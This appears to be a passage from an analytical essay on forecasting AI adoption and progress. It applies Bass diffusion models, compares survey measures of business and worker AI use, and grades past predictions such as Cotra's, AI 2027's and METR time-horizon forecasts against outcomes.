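New adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which here is ln(40)/0.41, or 9.0 years. Percentage growth in total adoption is a poor guide to when the peak will come. It falls from 146% in the second year to 46% in the sixth, when four-fifths of the market has yet to adopt and new adoption is still rising. A forecaster who took the falling percentage as a sign of saturation would be years too early.

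### Why early fits set the ceiling too low

Forecasters rarely know the ceiling, m, so they usually estimate it from the sales data along with p and q. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noticed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted so far. They refitted the model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimated q by about 10%. If those averages held while adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by over 40%.

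They then simulated data from the Bass model itself, so the model was correct by construction, and found drifts of about the same size. Early data contain too little information to estimate all three parameters accurately at once, and noise makes the estimates worse. In realistic cases, the estimates of m and p could each be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high.

The example shows why those errors are hard to catch. Suppose the true market is 100 million people and the forecaster's fit gives m = 80 million, p = 0.008 and q = 0.52. From year 5 to year 9, the fitted total number of adopters stays within about 7% of the true total. But the fitted curve peaks about a year early, and by year 15 it shows one million people adopting per year instead of the true three million.

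When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model and fitted it to six innovations, the estimates drifted more. The direction of the drift can also change. Bemmaor and Lee's *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) found opposite patterns depending on how the adoption curve is skewed. Its model assumes that people's propensity to buy follows a gamma distribution, as susceptibility did in the herd-immunity formulas. A low ceiling is therefore the first error to suspect in an early Bass fit, but a fixed 20% correction isn't justified.

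### Solar power

For years, successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual solar installations would flatten or dip slightly from the latest figure, but installations kept growing. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations.

On a Bass curve, new adoption is flat only at the peak, when about half of the eventual buyers have bought, so forecasting flat annual installations is less cautious than it may sound. In 2018, solar still supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity. After a year with 100 units installed, the next ten years add 1,000 units if installations stay flat and about 4,200 if they grow 25% a year.

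The potential market for solar was growing too. As manufacturers made more panels, the price fell, which brought in buyers who had found solar too expensive. A product can enlarge its own market this way, as AI companies hope theirs will, but a virus doesn't make more people susceptible by spreading.

The agency describes its main projections as scenarios under stated policies, so later subsidies may account for some of the gap. Solar is also famous because the projections failed so badly, so this one case can't show that adoption forecasts usually undershoot. OpenAI's own target for ChatGPT was too high. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late.

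### Who counts as an adopter

Anyone fitting a curve to AI adoption first has to choose a data series, and different series can give very different adoption rates. Suppose a town has 99 firms of five people and one firm of 500, and the only people who use AI at work are 100 employees of the large firm. Then 1% of firms use AI, about 50% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and about 10% of workers use it themselves.

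The American figures from the winter of 2025–26 differ in this way. Most of those below come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note comparing three surveys. The employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| What the survey measured | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day in the past week | 12% |
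| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Firms that use large language models, according to executives, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | 78% |

Allen thinks the gaps arise mainly because the surveys sample and weight firms differently. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of American firms, but they employ 56% of the workers and use AI the most. Yet weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which leaves most of the gap to 78% unexplained. The rest must come from differences in the questions, the samples and the people who answer. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than the people who fill in Census forms, and they may also feel pressure to report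 that their firms use it.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two commercial figures, both of which are higher. Ramp, which handles company spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026. In a McKinsey survey that spring, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisation, but 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as more than half of "all businesses", although the data cover only Ramp's customers. Payment data also leave out free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

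The growth rates also differ. The share of firms using AI grew 68% in the Census data in the year to September 2025, while the share of workers using generative AI grew 31% in the year to November. Much of that difference comes from the starting shares, which were under 6% for firms and 31% for workers. On logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, the growth rates are closer, at 0.56 per year for firms and 0.42 for workers.

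### Changed questions and changed samples

A forecaster who relies on one survey can still be misled when its questions change. From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share that said yes at 3.7% at the start and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which added uses such as marketing and accounting, and the figure jumped to about 17%.

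Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts AI use under the new question wording at 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Joining the old and new series gives a doubling time of about 13 months, but the doubling time is about 17 months within the old wording and 21 months within the new. Joining them makes growth look too fast, as a change in case definition can in epidemic data.

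The old wording had misled people in the other direction. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that several early papers took the low Census figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms. In Europe, where official surveys give firms a list of eight AI technologies, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Applying the European relationship to the United States predicted that 45% of firms would report using AI in October 2025 under the new question. The actual figure was 17%, which suggests that wording explains part of why the Census figures were low, and that data from other countries are a poor basis for converting answers to one question into estimates for the other.

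According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist opposed changing the survey question because it meant starting over and losing the trend since 2023. Asking the same firms both questions for a few months would have preserved the trend. Instead, the data have a gap just before the new question began, because a government shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*.

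The Bureau also draws a new sample of firms every year, which may explain a well-known false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at companies with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14% in July and then fell to 12%. The new sample began on 14 July 2025, so some of the dip could reflect different companies answering. AI use at large companies had not peaked, however. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart and found that their share, under the broader question, rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

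On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a new list of examples and a note that SI was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, compared with the 10% to 11% Allen found at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. If three in a hundred firms switched to "do not know" from "yes", that would offset about four months of growth in "yes" answers at the past year's pace, but the trend wouldn't change if they switched from "no".

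What can a forecaster do with the eleven months of data under one wording? The table extends them on three assumptions:

| Ceiling | Firms using AI, autumn 2027 | Autumn 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of firms | 33% | 48% |
| 100% of firms | 35% | 80% |
| None | 37% | 181% |

The last figure is impossible, so a forecaster can rule out the plain exponential here, unlike with time horizons. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits the whole record surprisingly well, because its growth rate is about 0.5 per year under both wordings. That isn't strong evidence for the ceiling, because the data are noisy and the sample changed again in the summer of 2026.

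Firms' own plans are a reasonable starting point for a six-month forecast of AI use, with a few points of error either way. Bonney and colleagues report that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months, and the Census figure for early May was 19.8%. TechInformed describes research that found adoption first fell short of firms' expectations, then exceeded them, and roughly matched them by late 2025. Plans are less useful for estimating how many firms will eventually use AI. Friesen (2026) reports in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* that planned use in Canada has more than doubled since 2024, while 52.7% of businesses still have no plans to use AI. Firms with no plans this year may adopt it later.

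### User counts and use per user

Companies' user counts are more current than surveys, but companies choose when to publish them. In the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 문 (2026) writes that ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, 900 million in February 2026 and a billion in July. Growth therefore slowed from about 25 million new users a month to 20 million, which 문 calls stagnation and attributes to competition from Google and Anthropic.

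An S-curve fitted to ChatGPT's weekly users in July would have put the inflection point in the past. By early November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), with the last 200 million added in two months. At the summer's pace, it would have had about 1.06 billion. Growth had slowed in the summer, but not because too few people were left to sign up.

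Weekly users also differ from the adopters in a Bass model because people who stop using ChatGPT drop out of the count. A rise of 200 million could come from new users, returning users or fewer people leaving, which have different implications for the ceiling.

That ceiling is at least roughly known. The world has about 8 billion people, so weekly users of any one product can double fewer than three more times from 1.2 billion. But total use is the number of users multiplied by the use per user, and population limits only the number of users. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Use among these executives could grow tenfold without any new users. The hours in a week don't cap use per user either, because one person can leave several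 AI agents working overnight.

The evidence so far that people are using AI more intensively is mixed. In Allen's household data, daily users made up 29% of all workplace users in November 2025, the same as a year before. But the number of people paying for ChatGPT grew faster than the number using it weekly, which rose by a third between February and December 2026. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives over 100 million paying users in December, while February's announcement listed over 50 million individual subscribers and another 9 million paying business users. The number of paying users grew by about 70% if December's total includes business users, and roughly doubled if it counts only individual subscribers.

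Forecasting revenue requires price as well. If users grow by a third, each uses three times as much, and the price per unit of use falls by two-thirds, revenue grows by only a third although use has quadrupled. Adoption surveys don't measure the price or quantity of tokens, the units of text that models process. Allen notes that whether AI infrastructure pays for itself depends on both, and that a few heavy uses such as software engineering might be enough.

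### Why early adopters mislead

The first firms to adopt AI are usually those with the most to gain from it. At the end of 2025, about a third of American professional services firms and 30% of finance firms used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Suppose 30 firms in every 100 are keen, with a 40% chance of adopting each year, and the other 70 are reluctant, with a 4% chance. In the first year, 14.8 firms adopt. A forecaster who applied that rate to the remaining firms each year would expect 55% adoption after five years, but the true figure would be 41%, because most of the keen firms adopt early.

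The forecast overshoots because it treats every firm as average, the same error epidemic forecasts made. But reluctance, unlike immunity, can fade. If the reluctant firms' yearly chance of adopting rose to 12% after the first year, because the product improved or their rivals had it, adoption would reach 57% and the same forecast would be slightly too low.

Price mostly affects who will ever adopt, so a price cut raises m, as it did for solar. Resistance from staff or customers lowers both m and q. Resistance could also grow with adoption, as caution grows with deaths in an epidemic, and use would then level off.

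The effect of regulation on AI adoption is less predictable than it looks. Health care is heavily regulated, yet in Kent Applied's series, AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over eleven months, while use across all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. A clinic counts as an adopter even if it uses AI only to schedule appointments, so rules on diagnosis would limit what clinics do with AI without reducing the share that use it.

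Redesigning work also takes time, and it affects the benefits of adoption more than the number of adopters. A firm can buy subscriptions in an afternoon, but changing who does which job, who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes can take years. Subscription counts don't measure how far those changes have progressed.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that this last step will govern AI's effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their claim that transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell illustrates the stages with law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread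 adoption by law firms is diffusion. On this view, nearly all the progress so far has been invention, and benchmarks measure only invention. Narayanan stresses in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

*AI as Normal Technology* uses electrification as its main historical analogy, according to a summary of the paper. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Organisations, safety requirements and institutions determined how quickly this happened, so a better motor wouldn't have helped much.

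The surveys support this argument. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI hadn't changed their total employment, up from 94.6% two years earlier. Yet the share of firms using AI roughly doubled over those two years, even under the question's old wording.

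ChatGPT's rapid growth doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly, because they accept that people can get access to AI instantly. ChatGPT reached a billion users in under four years, while Facebook took six years according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), or eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The two sources probably differ because Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the public in 2006. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that access amounts to integration, and the figure of 1.5 hours a week suggests they have a point. By the same logic, a disappointing model shouldn't count in their favour, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they found it strange that GPT-5's reception had persuaded people of their view.

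Better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from AI companies, where agents already do much of the research work described in the last section. METR thinks AI is causing most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is a large effect on a whole production process within about a year. This evidence also suggests how the analogy with electricity could fail. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and it may soon help to reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI companies are very unusual adopters, with expert staff, digital work and few outside rules, and that extending their experience to hospitals repeats the mistake of generalising from early adopters.

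That answer works for hospitals but much less well for software firms, or for any office whose work is already digital. "Decades" therefore seems too confident as a single forecast for the whole economy, and a forecaster would do better to set separate dates for different kinds of work. For the average firm, the executives' own expectations are a sensible starting point. They predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. These small effects are much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the AI companies' experience, and the predictions can be checked around the end of 2028. The forecast range should extend much further above these figures than below them, because most of these executives were judging tools that they used for an hour or two a week.

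## Checking the lessons against past AI forecasts

Applying several of the epidemic lessons would lower an AI forecast. That would make forecasts more accurate if they tend to be too high, but less accurate if they are already too low. A forecaster can check which is true by comparing earlier AI forecasts with what happened.

Most past AI forecasts with a date, a number and an outcome come from a small circle of people. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, registered predictions for 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by year's end. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts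 and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

| Made | Forecaster and target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| December 2024 | Cotra: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | Too low |
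| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey: the same revenue | About half the outcome | $30.5 billion | Too low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
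| January 2026 | Cotra: longest 50% horizon METR reports by the end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours in November | Slightly low so far |
| January 2026 | Cotra: top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | At least 166 | Close so far |
| March 2026 | Cotra: horizon on similar software tasks, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Too high so far |
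| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's model: AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November | Under 4% | About 1.7-fold, by one estimate | Too low |

The ranges in brackets run from the 20th to the 80th percentile. More of these forecasts were too low than too high, but three of the low ones are about AI companies' revenue in the same year.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

Cotra's review of the 2025 predictions found that the benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and the revenue forecast was much too low. Cotra noted that people usually assume the opposite, that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. The one benchmark Cotra clearly underestimated was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, roughly a week after Cotra registered the prediction.

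A low starting figure may explain roughly half of the revenue miss. The survey put the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, and Cotra thinks the forecast was just that figure multiplied by a growth rate. A friend found a figure nearer $6.4 billion, which would have given a forecast of about $24 billion at the same growth rate. The other half of the miss was growth that Cotra hadn't expected.

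The AI Digest survey, in which Cotra took part, shows a similar pattern. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. With a few weeks of 2025 left, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project judged the benchmark results to be more mixed, with scores above the forecast on cybersecurity, close to it on operating a computer, and below it on FrontierMath and two tests of engineering.

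The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and its valuation was four months behind. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was surprisingly slow. The best score rose from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75% in August 2025, a gain of 11 points compared with the 21 the scenario predicted.

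This may be partly because scores rise more slowly as a benchmark runs out of easy tasks, whereas revenue has no such limit. But one year is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate revenue. Some deployment forecasts were too high. OpenAI reached its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users seven months late, and American firms slightly overestimated how many of them would be using AI by May 2026.

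### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that the median was higher to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up.

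By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it at all.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. If that figure is accurate, the January forecast was nearly right and the March revision was almost four times too high.

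These figures are hard to compare because they come from three different sets of tasks. The 4 hours 49 minutes came from METR's original suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a second suite 15 days after Cotra's forecast, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was measured on that one. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the second suite unreliable, so that suite could not have properly confirmed a 24-hour horizon. The 27 hours came from a third set of tasks. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and chose not to think too hard about how they would affect the number.

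METR published the 12-hour estimate on 20 February and the 27-hour estimate nine months later. At one doubling every 110 days, 12 hours should have grown to about 67 in that time. Perhaps the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones for the same model. Or perhaps the 12-hour estimate was too high. The bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 5.3 hours, which would have grown to 30.

If the new tasks are responsible, the best models would reach about 87 hours on the second suite's scale by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast would then be far too low, and the March one would be fairly close.

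The January forecast will probably count as a success as worded, because it was about whatever METR reported. At the current growth rate, the horizon would rise from 27 hours to about 35 by the end of the year, still inside Cotra's range. But the three-hour gap between 24 and 27 means very little, because ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

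The Epoch Capabilities Index is an easier test because it was designed to incorporate new benchmarks. When the top score was 154, Cotra forecast that it would reach 169. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and newer models have since scored higher. The index has kept rising at roughly the same rate as before the forecast, as Cotra assumed it would.

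For time horizons, the long-run trend would have done worse than Cotra's adjusted version. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and a doubling time of 207 days. Extending that trend from o3 to 20 November 2026 gives about 13 hours, half of what METR reported. Lowering the forecast further to allow for a slowdown would have increased the error. Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which had a ceiling of under four hours, missed by more for this reason.

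### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project supported its scenario with a model of when "superhuman coders" would arrive, meaning AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the model and its code and found serious faults in both.

Part of the model projected METR's time horizons at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to an ordinary exponential and 40% to a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When one reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, with a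 median of 2035. On the second curve, with the model's central values, the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds back to 15 minutes take 44 months, and the horizon becomes infinite one month later.

The horizon required for a superhuman coder also makes little difference to the forecast date. Lifland thought it would need to be ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at six weeks. Lifland's requirement is about 80 times as long in working time, but the curve rises from six weeks to ten years in only eight months.

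titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% figure as exact, although few parameters mattered more, and that the evidence for it was weak. One argument for the faster curve was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than it really is, so the argument pointed the wrong way. Lifland agreed to remove it.

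I find these objections convincing, and they are a good reason to distrust the model's precision. But they don't show that its dates were too early, since a badly built model can still give roughly correct dates. titotal also warned that the recent speed-up in time horizons might be noise or a temporary bump. The speed-up has lasted so far, and METR's estimated doubling time has since shortened to 110 days.

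Time horizons fell short of the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. A line on the scenario's chart reached an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August, and even the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, the best model at the end of the year, was 4 hours 49 minutes.

The shortfall seems to have continued. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. That implies an 80% horizon of roughly 17 to 22 hours in the scenario. Much of the gap Naam found comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, not from an error in forecasting benchmark progress. METR's November measurement, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, is a fairer comparison. By that comparison, the scenario's horizon was still two to five times too long.

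The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario's overall pace, where 100% means that the world is progressing as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress in 2025 at 58% to 66% of that pace when it averages by category. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the group considers a worse guide. All of these figures are below 100%, so *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, even though its revenue forecast was slightly low.

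### Revisions in both directions

A scenario is not a median forecast, and none of the people behind *AI 2027* had 2027 as their median year. Their own forecasts moved a good deal afterwards:

| Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
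| August 2026 | Little change, slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A "Superhuman AI Researcher" probably arrives in 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, because the company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November date is therefore for a harder milestone, even though it is earlier than the spring one.

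In its February post, the AI Futures Project estimated that if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If computing power and staff grew more slowly, it would come about a year later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group then moved the dates forward and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. In August, it said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better models and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

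Three months later the group had changed its mind again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the change mainly to METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, implied less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

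The 1.7 comes from METR's central guesses about Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share of it. At the low end of METR's range for the speed-up, the same calculation would give only about 1.2, which would have been a much smaller shock to the August model. The group also tried several other ways of extrapolating to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and most of the dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. These estimates are less independent than they seem, because many of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's report on it.

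Other forecasters also revised their timelines. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence) before 2029 had become substantially less likely. An eight-hour time horizon by that month had seemed possible, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at well over eight hours.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 110 days is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though the forecast allows for it to come as late as 2027.

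In several of these cases, forecasters made a large revision after one or two new results, and the next results went the other way. When a forecaster says an old forecast was too low, that is evidence of their current view, and the old forecast shouldn't count as an error until the outcome is known. No outcome is known yet for any of the forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

### Tournaments and surveys

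Tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same question and fixing in advance how it will resolve. The Olympiad question is the best-known AI question to resolve so far. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), an article on the results, says the forecasters "were all wrong."

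The experts gave the right answer almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But this was a single event, and a close one, because both AI systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for gold. If each had scored one point less, the low probabilities would have looked sensible despite the same rapid progress.

The AI Digest survey has more questions and more recent answers. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 partway through, so the organisers could compare forecasts from before and after. It also means that two people who gave the same answer may have known different things. Every question was optional, and the people who answered presumably followed AI more closely than most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey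 was meant to help track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge. The survey is therefore a good test of how well people who already take fast progress seriously have forecast it, but a weaker guide to experts in general.

Most questions about the longer run have no outcomes yet, and even the forecasts can be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP, which it asked about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic pointed out that the institute had presented the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, when the panel had been judging which scenario would match reality best. The scenario that matches best may still not match well. The institute agreed to correct how it had presented the answers. The critic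 also suspected that the answers might not be probabilities at all, which would make it even harder to tell later whether they had been too high or too low.

### Effects on research, work and public opinion

Forecasts of AI's wider effects are the hardest to grade. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that AI's boost to software research was behind the pace of *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of that pace.

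AI probably did become much more useful to researchers in those months, but the basis for measuring its usefulness also changed. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that it had published *AI 2027* before METR's trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI. That trial led the group to lower its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the scenario looked behind schedule even though the benefit had grown over the year. The group thinks this arguably made its grade unfairly harsh. The November figure came from a different kind of evidence, METR's study of a single company.

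A correct benchmark forecast can also be a poor forecast of AI's usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Cotra's forecast of 169 on that index could be exactly right without showing whether an office could give its work to the model.

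The survey's forecasts of public concern were too high, an error about people's reactions rather than AI itself. In Gallup's December 2025 poll, only 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. A forecaster who was right about AI progress could easily have expected more people to worry about it.

### Which forecasts people remember

All of this evidence comes from forecasts that somebody checked, and those are unlikely to be typical. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay came out, and the essay later helped *AI 2027* find an audience. If a hundred people had written such essays in 2021, readers in 2025 would mostly have remembered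 the one that came true. The essay is still impressive, but it can't show how accurate AI forecasters were in general.

Dramatic forecasts are also more likely to become famous, so famous forecasts are more likely to turn out too high. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks. People keep returning to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, because it predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with whether AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

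One remedy is to grade every prediction a forecaster has published. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this for its own predictions. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. These grades are the report's own, but it prints the reasons for them, so readers can check them.

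Even a complete list like this is a poor test for bias. The forecasters mostly predicted that something unusual would happen within a year, so a miss usually means they expected too much. When something happens that they never thought of, there is no prediction to mark as wrong. Such a list will therefore show many more overshoots than undershoots, even if the forecasters underestimate AI as often as they overestimate it.

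There are also far fewer separate outcomes than forecasts. Cotra, Lifland and the AI Digest crowd all underestimated the same companies' revenue in the same year, so their three misses count as one outcome. The 2025 benchmark results mostly depended on the same handful of models. Grouped this way, the forecasts in the table at the start of this section cover perhaps five or six outcomes, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence of bias. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, five independent errors would all go in the same direction one time in 16.

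So the correction to an AI forecast should depend on the kind of forecast. This record doesn't justify lowering all capability forecasts, as the epidemic overshoots might suggest, and it is too limited to justify raising them all. The dates in a dramatic scenario such as *AI 2027* should probably be later, at least for benchmarks and time horizons, while a plain extension of METR's long-run trend has been too low since 2025. I would raise revenue forecasts slightly.

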